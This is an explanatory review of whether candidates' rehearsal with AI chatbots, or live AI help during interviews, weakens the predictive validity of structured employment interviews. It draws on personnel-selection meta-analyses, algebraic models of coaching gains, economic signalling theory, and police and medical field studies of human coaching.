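# AI coaching and the validity of assessment interviews

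## What assessment interviews measure and how their validity is judged

An assessment interview produces a score used to help decide whether someone gets a job, a promotion, a training place or clearance for a role. Almost every employer uses one. A 1965 survey of 852 organisations, cited by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues in *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (1994), found that 99% interviewed candidates. Medical schools, airlines and police forces also use interviews. From an hour or less of talk, the organisation tries to predict how a person will work for years. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of these predictions for decades, but their best-known estimates rest on studies done before today's chatbots existed.

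Candidates can now prepare with a chatbot. An applicant to an English police force, for example, could read in the College of Policing's *Online assessments candidate guide* how assessors will judge her, paste the list of competencies into a chatbot, ask for twenty likely questions and answer them aloud. The chatbot could mark each answer and suggest a better one, and she could repeat this every evening for two weeks at almost no cost. This would probably break no rule. *Using AI in our application process*, the policy of the graduate police recruitment programme Police Now, allows applicants to practise with AI and ask it for question types and expected answers. She might then sit the interview without help and score well.

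AI rehearsal means practising with a language model before an interview that the candidate then sits alone. When a police applicant prepares this way, the question is whether the force can still learn as much from her score about the officer she will become as it could have from the same score ten years ago. An applicant who reads out a chatbot's answers from a second screen during the interview is using live AI assistance, which raises a different problem.

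### How a structured interview works

Most of the research is on structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on set scales. Interviews can be more or less structured. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) uses a list of 15 components of structure, including basing the questions on an analysis of the job, limiting follow-up questions, rating each answer separately and training the interviewers. The interviews in the literature it reviews had about six of the 15 on average, so two interviews described as structured may share few of these components.

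Assessment interviews mostly use two kinds of question, past-behaviour and situational. *Structured Interviews* (2008), a guide from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, gives an example of each for interpersonal skills. The past-behaviour question asks the candidate to describe dealing with people who were "difficult, hostile, or distressed", including who they were, what the candidate did and how it turned out. The situational question asks what the candidate would do if an angry client came to their desk about an overdue cheque. She was told that the office sent it five days ago, but it has not arrived, she has bills to pay and nobody will help her.

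Interviewers then place each answer on a scale. The agency's version has five levels:

| Level | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| 5, expert | Copes with exceptionally difficult situations; others come to this person for advice |
| 4, advanced | Copes with considerably difficult situations, with little or no guidance |
| 3, intermediate | Copes with difficult situations, with occasional guidance |
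| 2, basic | Copes with somewhat difficult situations, with frequent guidance |
| 1, awareness | Copes only with the simplest situations, under close guidance |

Experienced staff write sample answers for each level, and interviewers compare what they hear with the samples.

Past-behaviour questions rest on the premise that people will act as they have acted before, and situational questions on the premise that people do what they intend to do. In the studies that Levashina and colleagues reviewed, however, answers to situational questions mostly reflected job knowledge or reasoning ability, while answers to past-behaviour questions reflected experience and perhaps some personality traits. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, asks whether interviews measure personality, ability, integrity, knowledge or all of these, and researchers have not agreed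 on an answer. This uncertainty matters for coaching because a chatbot can teach someone in a few minutes the approved way to calm an angry client, and can write a good story about ten years of doing so, but cannot provide the experience itself.

### What a validity of .42 is worth

The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If interview scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, a candidate who scores 3.6 is one standard deviation above average.

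The effect size d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If candidates who rehearsed average 3.3, the rest average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.6, then d is 0.5, and the typical rehearsed candidate outscores about 69% of the others. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a d of 0.23 between White and Black candidates on structured interviews and 0.79 on cognitive ability tests. The smaller gap on interviews matters to employers who want both good performance and a diverse workforce.

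Criterion-related validity, or "validity" for short, is the correlation between interview scores and a later measure of job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores are related. If the correlation is .42, the best guess for someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the interview is that they will perform .42 of a standard deviation above average at work.

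The current best-known estimate of the validity of structured interviews is .42, which means that scores explain about 18% of the variance in performance (.42 squared). That is enough to improve hiring noticeably. If an employer with 500 applicants for 100 places hired at random, about 50 of the 100 people hired would perform better than the average applicant. If it hired the 100 highest scorers on a structured interview, about 74 would. With an unstructured interview, for which the estimated validity is .19, about 61 would. The average person hired by structured interview would perform 0.59 standard deviations above the average applicant (the top fifth of scorers average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.40 × .42 = 0.59). If two applicants were picked at random, the one with the higher structured-interview score would be the better worker about 64% of the time.

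People often misinterpret shares of variance. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of interviews, meaning that it statistically combines the results of many separate studies. *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), a trade-press article from Recruiting News Network, reported from this meta-analysis that interviews explain 9% of the variance in performance, and took this as proof that they do not work. Explaining 9% of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of .30. In the example above, an interview with that correlation would still give the employer about 67 better-than-average hires, compared with 50 from the hat.

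Job performance includes both task performance, which is how well a person does the core duties of the job, and contextual performance, which is helpful, conscientious conduct beyond those duties, such as covering for a colleague or volunteering for an unpopular shift. A supervisor's overall rating may mix the two in any proportion, and Sackett and colleagues complain that validity studies often fail to report what the rating covered. An interview could predict one kind of performance well and the other badly, and coaching could weaken its prediction of one without affecting the other.

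### Range restriction, and why the estimates fell

An employer estimating an interview's validity knows the later performance only of the people it hired. If it hired them for their interview scores, those scores are all high and similar, so they predict performance less well than they would among all applicants. This effect is called range restriction. For example, if an interview has a true validity of .42 among applicants and the employer hires only the top fifth of scorers, the correlation between scores and performance among those hired will be about .21.

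A standard formula undoes the damage. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The corrected correlation is then

r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)).

In the example, U is 2.14, and the formula turns .21 back into .42. Researchers agree on the formula but dispute which value of U to put into it.

In a predictive study, researchers score applicants, wait, and then measure the performance of those who were hired. Because this is slow, most researchers run concurrent studies instead, in which they interview current employees and compare the scores with the employees' current performance ratings. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined were concurrent. The employees in concurrent studies were hired by some other method, so their scores on the new interview may vary almost as much as applicants'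 scores would. But a concurrent study has no applicants, so researchers can't calculate U from it. For decades, meta-analysts took an average U from the predictive studies, where restriction can be severe, and applied it to all the studies, including concurrent ones.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the textbook numbers were inflated because analysts had corrected concurrent studies using ratios of employee to applicant score spread taken from predictive studies. Suppose a concurrent study finds a raw correlation of .30, and the employees' scores spread 90% as widely as applicants' scores. The correct figure is .33, but an analyst who borrows a ratio of 60% from a predictive study gets .46. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they saw no sound basis for choosing a ratio, a rule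 they call conservative estimation. Average validities for many methods dropped by .10 to .20.

They kept a separate correction for noise in the supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only in part, and this disagreement lowers the correlation. The researchers usually assume a reliability of .60 for these ratings, so the correction divides the raw correlation by about .77, which raises a figure just under .33 to .42.

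The table compares the new estimates with those of Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, whose 1998 summary had been the standard reference. The last column shows the validity that each method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
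| Work sample (doing part of the job under observation) | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Structured interviews ranked highest, mainly because the validity estimates for other methods fell further. Sackett and colleagues report a later review of 113 studies from this century, in which the estimate for cognitive ability was even lower, at .23.

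### The objections

The revision is still disputed. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that heavy restriction is uncommon in concurrent studies. They estimate that it occurs only when the employer originally hired no more than one in ten applicants, on a basis that correlates above .70 with the method under study.

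Kulikowski objects that people sort themselves into jobs by ability whether or not anyone tests them, so employees in one occupation are always more alike in ability than the applicants were. He also points out that the evidence on structured interviews is much smaller, with 105 studies of 7,864 people against 884 studies of 88,894 people for cognitive ability. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, argue that the ranking itself is flawed because it places corrected figures next to uncorrected ones and compares a method (the interview, which can measure almost anything) with a trait (cognitive ability). Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints are unrelated to the rule about range restriction.

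In an earlier study, *Moving Forward Indirectly*, Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014) corrected 92 interview coefficients, assuming that employers had selected people on something related to the interview rather than the interview itself. Their validity estimates were .20 for the least structured interviews, then .46, .71 and .70 as structure increased. A careful analyst can therefore put the validity of a well-structured interview at .42 or .70, depending on the correction used.

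The critics have a fair case against the ranking, especially where it demotes cognitive tests, but the ranking hardly matters for the effect of coaching. All these estimates show that structured interviews predict performance, so coaching could make them less predictive. If a 2026 study found a validity of .35, comparing it with .42 would not measure the damage from AI rehearsal, because the choice of correction alone changes the figure by more than that difference. A useful study has to compare rehearsed and unrehearsed candidates for the same job and treat both groups' data in the same way.

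### Why one interview predicts and another does not

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely between settings. It should fall between .18 and .66 in four out of five settings, so Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the estimate as ".42, plus or minus .24". Huffcutt and Murphy note in *Structured interviews* that this is the widest spread among the leading methods, and they want researchers to find out what causes the variation instead of trying to raise the average.

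Interview design explains some of the spread in validity. Levashina and colleagues report an uncorrected validity of .35 for past-behaviour interviews with sample answers on the scoring scale, and .26 for those without. Huffcutt and Murphy also point to the load on memory. To answer a past-behaviour question, a candidate has to work out what the interviewer wants, search years of memory, choose the best episode, recall its details and shape them into a story, all within seconds and under stress. Some capable people cannot do this, while others speak so well that a thin record sounds impressive. Speaking well is a fair advantage in sales but a source of error when the job is tax accounting. Rehearsing with a chatbot gives capable but tongue-tied candidates time to find the right episode, and it also helps anyone who wants to sound more polished.

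In a 2004 meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues cite, predictive studies gave validities about .10 lower than concurrent ones, for both kinds of question. Applicants may shade their answers because they want the job, which employees in a concurrent study already have. The gap could also arise because employees can draw on the work their supervisor is rating, or because range restriction is often worse in predictive studies. Still, if concurrent studies of interviews outnumber predictive ones by the usual four to one, the familiar validity estimate of .42 comes mostly from people who had little reason to prepare.

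### From learning the criteria to live help

Coaching, in the broad sense, is any preparation meant to raise an interview score. The mildest kind is learning what the interviewers will assess. Police applicants can read much of this in official guides. Candidates without such a guide have to infer what quality each question is meant to measure, a skill psychologists call the ability to identify criteria. A 2007 study discussed by Levashina and colleagues found that candidates who are good at this get higher ratings. A chatbot can make the inference for candidates who paste in the question.

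Next, the candidate practises delivery by picking a real episode, putting it in order and telling it aloud until the account is clear. This is honest impression management, which means presenting true facts about oneself in the most favourable way. Interviewers generally want candidates to do it, because a muddled account of good work helps neither the candidate nor the interviewer.

Scripting goes further, because the candidate memorises an answer that someone or something else wrote. Even if all the facts in it are true, the candidate didn't choose them or come up with the reasoning and tone, which are part of what the interviewer is trying to score.

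Faking, also called deceptive impression management, means deliberately distorting or making up answers to create a better impression. The types that Levashina and colleagues describe include embellishing a real experience, hiding an unflattering one, insincerely flattering the interviewer, and fabricating an experience. In one set of studies, most undergraduate job applicants did at least some of this. Applicants once had to invent a false story themselves, but a language model can now supply the names, the setback and the lesson learned. Civil Service Careers' *A candidate's guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment*, written for applicants to the British civil service, allows them to use AI to prepare but forbids using it to give false or misleading information at any stage.

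Candidates who have done any of these things still face the interviewer alone. They have to understand a question they may not have expected, find something to say and cope with the follow-up. With live help, they no longer have to do this on their own. Thames Valley Police's *AI Guidance for Applicants* prohibits AI tools, coaching software and other people from supplying answers during a live interview, and the force may remove an applicant who breaks the rule. If software answers the question about the angry client, the interviewer is scoring the software's answer, and the officer will not have that help when meeting the client.

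Whether a candidate answers honestly is a separate question from whether she has live help. She can recite an invented story from memory, or read a true account of her own experience from a hidden screen. Employers have difficulty telling these situations apart in an asynchronous video interview, in which candidates record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. A candidate may have practised a fluent two-minute answer for a week, or a chatbot may have written it in the thirty seconds after the question appeared.

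## Theory: when coaching lowers, raises or leaves validity unchanged

Suppose two police applicants both score 3.6 in an interview. One did not prepare. The other would have scored 3.0 without help but gained 0.6 from two weeks of practice with a chatbot. The force cannot tell the applicants apart by their scores. This does not necessarily make the interview less accurate, because the effect depends on how gains vary across the whole pool of applicants. A little algebra answers much of the question.

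Write each candidate's result as

score = uncoached score + coaching gain,

where the uncoached score is what she would have got in the same interview without preparing. Measure both in standard deviations of the uncoached scores, so that 0.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.6 counts as a gain of 1. Call the validity of the uncoached scores r, and the validity of the scores the employer actually sees r′. The starting value of r is .42, the estimate from Sackett and colleagues. All the other inputs are worked illustrations: round figures that show how the arithmetic behaves, not measurements of how much chatbots help.

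### Equal gains, unequal uptake

If coaching raises every candidate's score by the same amount, validity doesn't change. The differences between candidates' scores stay the same, so the correlation with performance remains .42. An employer that hires the top hundred applicants will hire the same hundred people. An employer with a fixed pass mark will pass more people, but that is a separate problem from validity. Exactly equal gains are an idealized case. For example, on a scale that stops at 5, a candidate already at 4.8 cannot gain another 0.6.

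Now let only some candidates rehearse. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities (how far they move together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. A gain that has nothing to do with merit adds nothing to the covariance between scores and performance, but it does spread the scores out. If a share p of candidates gains d and the rest gain nothing, the variance of the gain is p(1 − p)d². The variance of the scores therefore rises from 1 to 1 + p(1 − p)d², and

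r′ = r ÷ √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With a gain of one standard deviation, and an employer that hires the top tenth of scorers, the formula and the bell curve give these results:

| Share who rehearse | Validity | Chance of reaching the top tenth, unrehearsed | Chance of reaching the top tenth, rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .420 | 10% | – |
| 10% | .402 | 7.5% | 33% |
| 50% | .376 | 2.6% | 17% |
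| 90% | .402 | 1.3% | 11% |
| Everyone | .420 | – | 10% |

Rehearsal lowers validity most when half the candidates do it, because p(1 − p) is then at its largest. If chatbots turn rehearsal from a minority habit into a nearly universal one, validity should fall and then recover.

Random unfairness of a plausible size has a fairly small effect on a structured interview's validity. Even in the worst case, when half the candidates rehearse, a gain of half a standard deviation lowers validity only from .42 to .41. To halve it to .21 at the same uptake, coaching would have to add almost 3.5 standard deviations, or about two points on the scale in the police example.

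Coaching can change who gets the job, though. If half the candidates rehearse and gain one standard deviation from it, about 87% of the top tenth are people who rehearsed. The cut-off for the top tenth is then 1.94 standard deviations above the uncoached average. Unrehearsed candidates have to score that high without help, while rehearsed candidates reach it if they would have scored 0.94 above the average without rehearsing, and far more people on a bell curve are above 0.94 than above 1.94. The imbalance grows as selection gets stricter, with rehearsed candidates making up 69% of the top half of scorers and 95% of the top hundredth.

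The employer loses less than these percentages suggest. Without coaching, the top tenth would perform 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.67 when half the pool is coached. In the half-coached pool, however, hires who did not rehearse perform 0.97 above average and those who did perform 0.62 above, so the employer has passed over some very good unrehearsed applicants for less good rehearsed ones. At 90% uptake the interview's validity has almost recovered, so an employer that tracked only the correlation would not notice that someone who declines to rehearse, perhaps because she thinks it is cheating, has one eighth of a rehearsed applicant's chance of being hired.

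### When the gain itself predicts performance

So far the gain has been blind to merit. Real gains will differ from person to person, and they may go to better or worse workers. Let s be the standard deviation of the gain, r_CY its correlation with job performance, and r_TC its correlation with the uncoached score. The covariance between scores and performance becomes r + s·r_CY, the variance of the scores becomes 1 + s² + 2s·r_TC, and so

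r′ = (r + s·r_CY) ÷ √(1 + s² + 2s·r_TC).

With s = .5 and both correlations at zero, validity is .376. Half uptake gives the same figure because a gain of 1 for half the pool has a standard deviation of .5. If the gain correlates .3 with performance, validity is .51, which is higher than the .42 without coaching. In the half-uptake case, a correlation of .3 means that the people who rehearsed perform 0.6 standard deviations better on the job than those who didn't, even though the two groups would have scored the same uncoached. A correlation of about .10, or a performance gap of 0.2 standard deviations, is enough to keep validity at .42.

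The psychologist Bernd Marcus has argued since 2009 that a gain from polishing one's answers can carry information about job performance. *Tell me sweet little lies*, by Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, summarises his self-presentation theory, in which applicants differ in how much they want to meet the employer's expectations and in how well they can do it. This skill depends on abilities such as general intelligence and the ability to identify criteria, both of which also correlate with job performance. Buehl and colleagues add that faking in an interview is hard mental work. Within seconds, the candidate has to come up with a story that answers the question and fits anything the interviewer knows or could find out, while also monitoring her own manner. A candidate who can do all that has shown the employer something useful, even if the employer was asking about something else.

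They expect this to work for task performance only. Their argument borrows a distinction that the psychologist Walter Mischel drew between strong situations, where everybody knows how to behave, and weak ones, where people fall back on their own character. A job interview is a strong situation. Hardly any applicant admits to refusing to help colleagues, so the answers hide the differences in personality that drive contextual performance. For one and the same rehearsal, then, r_CY could be .3 for task performance and zero for contextual performance. If both validities started at .42, one would rise to .51 while the other fell to .376. (Buehl and colleagues' own experiment with German students, in which they compared honest and applicant-style interviews, pointed the same way.)

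Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, think this line of argument is a mistake. They write about questionnaires, but much of their case also applies to interviews. Their example is a test of conscientiousness for hiring wedding planners. If applicants' scores really reflect social skill, the test may still predict performance, but the employer still doesn't know who is conscientious. The employer may also be paying twice for the same information, if another test already measures the skills behind faking.

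Tett and Simonet also worry about what performance ratings measure. A worker who is good at managing impressions may do well only when her supervisor is watching. Her interview score and performance rating will then agree because she impressed both the interviewer and the supervisor, and this agreement will be counted as evidence that the interview is valid. Tett and Simonet cite a 2011 study in which people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale also behaved worse at work, for instance by breaking rules. If a gain correlates −.2 with following rules, and s is .5, a validity of .42 for predicting rule-following falls to .29.

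In his reply, Marcus rejected both slogans, "faking is good" and "faking is bad", and called faking's consequences for validity ambivalent. Tett, Simonet and colleagues (2022), in *Faking Is as Faking Does*, answered that he relies on an outdated idea of validity that treats prediction as enough. If the question is only whether interview scores still predict performance, Marcus has the stronger argument, because covariance counts in the formula whatever its source. But the point about charmed supervisors is a good reason to prefer performance measures that do not depend on the supervisor's opinion. Of the personality-test studies that Tett and Simonet collect, some found that faking weakened prediction, some found little effect and some found an improvement.

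Marcus's theory is reassuring about coaching in general but may not be about AI rehearsal, because it applies to candidates who work out for themselves what the employer wants, and a chatbot can now do that for them. Differences in this skill presumably contribute to the existing validity of .42. Suppose that a fifth of the variance in today's scores comes from self-presentation skill, that this part is independent of the rest, and that it correlates .3 with performance. If chatbots bring every candidate up to the same level, that fifth disappears and validity falls from .42 to .32. If the skill is unrelated to job performance, the same levelling removes noise and raises validity to .47. Universal uptake is sure to be harmless only if all candidates gain equally, and they don't if a chatbot most helps those who are worst at working out what the employer wants.

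### When everyone's answers become alike

*A Theoretical Model of Psychometric Effects of Faking on Assessment Procedures* (Salgado, 2016) predicts a different kind of damage, in which faking raises the average score and shrinks the standard deviation, so that candidates bunch together near the top. Salgado calls this homogenisation and argues that it lowers both reliability and validity. He meant the model to cover interviews as well as questionnaires, but he tested it on 46 studies of a single personality questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R. The means and standard deviations changed as he expected, but as Buehl and colleagues point out, he did not test the predicted effect on validity.

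Bunching alone does not lower validity. If coaching halved every distance between candidates, the correlation with performance would stay at .42, just as it would if the employer switched from a ten-point scale to a five-point one. Bunching lowers validity when it is combined with rater error, because interviewers still misjudge answers, get tired and disagree with each other just as much when candidates are more alike.

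Suppose the interview has a reliability of .75, which means that three quarters of the variance in scores reflects real differences between candidates' answers and one quarter is rater error. The real part then has a standard deviation of .87 and the error part one of .50. Coaching halves the real part to .43 and leaves the error alone. The total variance drops from 1 to .44, while the covariance with performance drops by half, from .42 to .21. Dividing .21 by the new standard deviation of .66 gives a validity of about .32. If k is the fraction of the real differences that survives and R is the original reliability, the general formula is

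r′ = r × k ÷ √(R × k² + 1 − R).

Validity is .19 when only a quarter of the real differences remain, and .08 when a tenth remain. Figures that low seem implausible for a candidate who rehearsed and then sat the interview alone, but plausible with live AI assistance. If most candidates read out answers from the same few language models, their scores mainly reflect small differences in wording and interviewers' mistakes.

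An employer can repair this kind of damage by collecting more independent ratings. Four times as many would halve the rater error, which in the example brings validity back to .42. Extra ratings can't repair the damage from partial uptake, because the unearned gain is in the answer itself and more raters would only measure it more precisely.

The two kinds of damage also affect the spread of scores differently. Partial uptake spreads scores out. Scores draw together only if weaker candidates gain sufficiently more than stronger ones. In the formula for unequal gains, the standard deviation shrinks when r_TC is below −s/2. Tett and Simonet give a reason to expect weaker candidates to gain more: people who are truly low on a quality have the most room to fake upward. If s = .5, r_TC = −.5, and the gain adds no information about performance beyond the uncoached score, then r_CY is −.21, the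 standard deviation of scores falls to .87, and validity falls to .36, before any allowance for rater error.

Under Salgado's model, then, AI rehearsal should raise average scores, narrow their spread and reduce agreement between interviewers. An employer could check these predictions fairly soon from its own records. If the spread has widened, something other than homogenisation is affecting the scores.

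### What it costs to give a good answer

Economists have asked how much effort it takes a candidate to look good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a signal cannot separate strong applicants from weak ones unless the strong ones can acquire it with less money, time or mental strain. His main example was education.

In Spence's model, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5. The employer can't see ability, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everybody else. Reaching that threshold raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for a weak worker only if the threshold is below 1 unit, and for a strong worker only if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even if they learn nothing from their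 education.

The same model can be applied to interview preparation instead of education, with a chatbot lowering the cost of preparing. If the chatbot cuts that cost to a tenth for both groups, a threshold between 10 and 20 units still separates them. If it brings the weak group's cost down to the strong group's 0.5, no threshold works, because any standard high enough to deter weak candidates deters strong ones too. In this model, lower preparation costs are harmless as long as employers can raise their standards, but narrowing the gap in cost between the groups ruins the signal.

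Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes something in between: AI saves weaker candidates more effort, which narrows the gap in cost without closing it. Suppose AI cuts the cost per unit for Spence's workers to 0.3 for weak candidates and 0.2 for strong ones. The threshold must now lie between 3.3 and 5 units. A strong candidate who used to prove herself with 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5, now needs 3.3 units, at a cost of 0.67. Her total cost rises even though each unit costs her less, because she has to outdo rivals who can imitate her more easily. Vaccari reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model that includes the AI companies' prices, and finds that this extra effort can outweigh what candidates save by using AI.

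Interviews have a further weakness that education in Spence's model does not, because interview scores have a maximum. If a top score of 5 takes only 3 units of preparation, strong candidates cannot score higher by preparing more, and both groups cluster at the top. Economists call this pooling. It is a version of Salgado's bunching, and the model explains why it happens.

In Vaccari's model, candidates can also offer evidence that AI is less able to produce for them, such as a supervised work trial. He assumes that strong candidates have a bigger advantage there than in polished written work, so a long enough trial can stop everyone pooling. He warns that more checking can sometimes leave the employer knowing less, because a monopoly AI provider may respond by aiming its product at weaker candidates. This seems a remote worry for interviews, because a candidate looking for a practice partner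 already has several chatbots to choose from. In the same model, candidates' signals fully reveal their ability when several companies sell the same technology at competitive prices.

This model and the one in *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studied job proposals on a freelancing platform, are mainly about written applications, where AI can produce what the employer reads. Live AI assistance fits that description, but AI rehearsal fits it only in part, since an unexpected follow-up question is still easier for someone who has done the work. The signalling argument therefore implies that rehearsal should make the answers candidates can prepare in advance less informative, and that live assistance should make the other answers less informative too.

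Bangerter, Roulin and König (2012), in *Personnel Selection as a Signaling Game*, brought these ideas into personnel psychology. They distinguish costly signals, such as a degree, from signals that are hard to fake because the candidate can't control them, such as working memory in an ability test. Costly signals are more fragile, because technology can make them easy to produce. Bangerter and colleagues tentatively put answers to past-behaviour questions in the hard-to-fake group, reasoning that it is difficult to describe in detail how you behaved in a job you never had. That was reasonable in 2012, though they noted that advice books already offered techniques for such questions. A language model that supplies the detail moves these answers towards the costly group, because they become easier to fake, and it also reduces the effort needed to produce them.

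They also proposed that a method's validity falls when either honest effort or cheating becomes easier. As circumstantial evidence, they cited declines over the years in the measured validity of integrity tests, work samples and assessment centres (in which candidates go through a series of simulated work exercises). Nobody had shown why these declines occurred. The researchers who found the decline for assessment centres suspected range restriction, which would make it a statistical effect rather than a sign of an arms race. The proposition is plausible but was largely untested when they made it.

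How much candidates manipulate an interview depends partly on how much weight the employer gives it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker whose data become less informative the more heavily the decision depends on them, because people then have more reason to manipulate the data. They advise committing in advance to giving the data less weight than they seem to deserve. Without that commitment, an employer that has discouraged manipulation will be tempted to rely fully on the more informative scores that result. An employer that hires on the interview alone therefore invites more rehearsal than one that counts it for a third of the decision. Reducing the weight probably works less well against chatbots than against paid coaches, because when practice is free, even a small benefit makes it worthwhile.

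*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) summarises a related result by the same two economists. As stakes rise or a signal becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about people's skill at gaming and less about their underlying quality. In Marcus's case, how much the employer loses therefore depends on whether skill at gaming is useful in the job. Spence similarly observed in a footnote that the cost of a signal can be related to one kind of ability and not another. For example, smooth storytelling may be a decent signal of a future detective's skill with witnesses but no indication of how well she drives.

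### What a study would have to measure

To use the formulas, a researcher needs to know how many candidates rehearse, how much they gain, how widely the gains vary, how large the rater error is, and how the gains correlate with uncoached scores and with later performance. Surveys can give a rough estimate of how many candidates rehearse, and an afternoon's experiment can measure the average gain, but the two correlations are harder to estimate.

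Interviewing people before and after rehearsal and correlating their improvement with their first score is a misleading way to test whether weak candidates gain more. Anyone who was unlucky with the raters the first time will tend to improve the second time, coached or not. With a reliability of .75 and an identical real gain for everyone, the measured improvement would still correlate about −.35 with the first score. Buehl and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the part of the second score that the first score does not predict. A control group that sits two interviews without rehearsing would also show how much of this correlation is due to luck.

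The correlation between gain and performance matters most, because in the example above coaching lowers validity when this correlation is below about .10 and raises it when the correlation is higher. It is also the slowest to measure, because researchers have to wait until the candidates have worked for some time. It needs separate estimates for task performance, contextual performance and rule-breaking, because gain may relate quite differently to each.

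Computing validity separately for rehearsed and unrehearsed candidates cannot reveal the harm that arises when only some candidates rehearse. If rehearsal adds one standard deviation to the score of everyone who does it, validity is .42 within each group and falls only when the employer ranks both groups on one list. Comparing a half-rehearsed pool with an unrehearsed one would reveal the fall from .42 to .376, but a study would need about 5,700 people in each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more people in total than in all the studies behind the .42 estimate.

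A better test is whether rehearsed people perform worse at work than unrehearsed people with the same interview score. If rehearsal raises scores by one standard deviation and the gain is unrelated to merit, they should perform .42 of a standard deviation worse. A study of about 180 people, half of them rehearsed, would have the same 80% chance of detecting this difference if it could measure performance perfectly. With ordinary supervisor ratings, it would need about 330 people, and more if the employer had hired only the top scorers.

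The researcher would also have to decide who rehearses, because volunteers may be more conscientious than other people or more worried about their chances. Random assignment would solve this if applicants kept to it, but nobody can stop them from rehearsing with a chatbot at home. The researcher can probably do no more than offer good coaching to a random half of the applicants, ask everyone what they actually did, and accept that the difference between the groups will be smaller than the true effect.

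## Field studies of human coaching in police, fire and medical selection

One American city came fairly close to that design in the 1990s, but it offered coaching to every candidate and let them choose whether to attend. The candidates were police officers and firefighters competing for promotion, and an interview panel asked them situational questions. Medical schools have since produced a second group of studies, mostly of commercial coaching. All of this work concerns human coaches, and most of it predates chatbots, but it is the nearest precedent for AI rehearsal because the candidates prepared with help and then answered alone.

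### The Atlanta promotion interviews

Todd Maurer, a researcher at Georgia State University, and Jerry Solamon, who worked for the City of Atlanta, built the programme. Their aims, given in *The Science and Practice of a Structured Employment Interview Coaching Program* (Maurer and Solamon, 2006), were to help candidates prepare and to find out whether the help changed scores, without harming the interview's reliability or validity. If possible, they wanted to improve both.

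*Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) describes a two-hour coaching session that covered the different types of interview, general advice such as keeping eye contact and watching the time, and the rules of the interview ahead. Candidates acted out interviews, watched others do so and got feedback on their own performance. The coaches also went through the exact guidelines that interviewers would use for scoring, which a candidate using a chatbot usually has to guess.

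In the first study, published in 1998, Maurer, Solamon and Troxtel compared candidates who attended coaching with those who did not, across four jobs. Those who attended scored higher in the interview for three of the four jobs, after the researchers controlled for differences in job knowledge and motivation. Every candidate had received a list of the knowledge, skills and abilities that the interview would assess, so the coached candidates' advantage came from something more than knowing the criteria. Klehe and colleagues use this result to argue that coaching is separate from disclosing the criteria.

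A second study, of 213 candidates in 2001, again linked coaching to higher scores. This time the researchers looked at what candidates did with the advice. *Employment Interview Preparation* (Hansen and Hansen, 2006) reports that the session encouraged candidates to organise their answers before speaking and let them practise on five sample questions. This kind of coaching is legitimate. An officer who knows how to handle a hostile crowd, but explains the steps out of order and forgets to mention calling for backup, will score below her real knowledge until somebody teaches her to organise her answer.

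People who give up two hours for a voluntary session may simply be better candidates, and the controls for knowledge and motivation can only partly rule this out. In a separate experiment, reported in *The effect of coaching interviewees on subsequent interview performance*, Tross and Maurer (2008) assigned 144 participants to one of three levels of coaching: an introduction, an introduction with awareness training, or both plus skill training. Participants with fuller coaching got higher ratings in a structured interview about past experience, and what they had learned about interviews explained part of the effect. Because the researchers decided who got which coaching, keenness is a much less likely explanation, and it seems safe to conclude that good coaching can raise interview scores. The experiment did not measure later job performance, so it cannot show whether coaching makes the scores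 more or less accurate.

### Higher validity among coached candidates

One Atlanta-style study did. Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008), in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*, used the interview scores of 146 public-safety employees to predict their later performance. Both validity and reliability were higher among the coached employees than among the uncoached ones. (The 146 are both groups together. *Does interview coaching increase validity?* (2008), a blog post for personnel specialists that recommended coaching on the strength of this study, took them all to be coached.)

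Maurer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coaching. The coaching in their study directed candidates to the content the interview covered and helped them convey it accurately. Their findings do not apply to the other kind, which teaches candidates to raise their scores by peripheral means.

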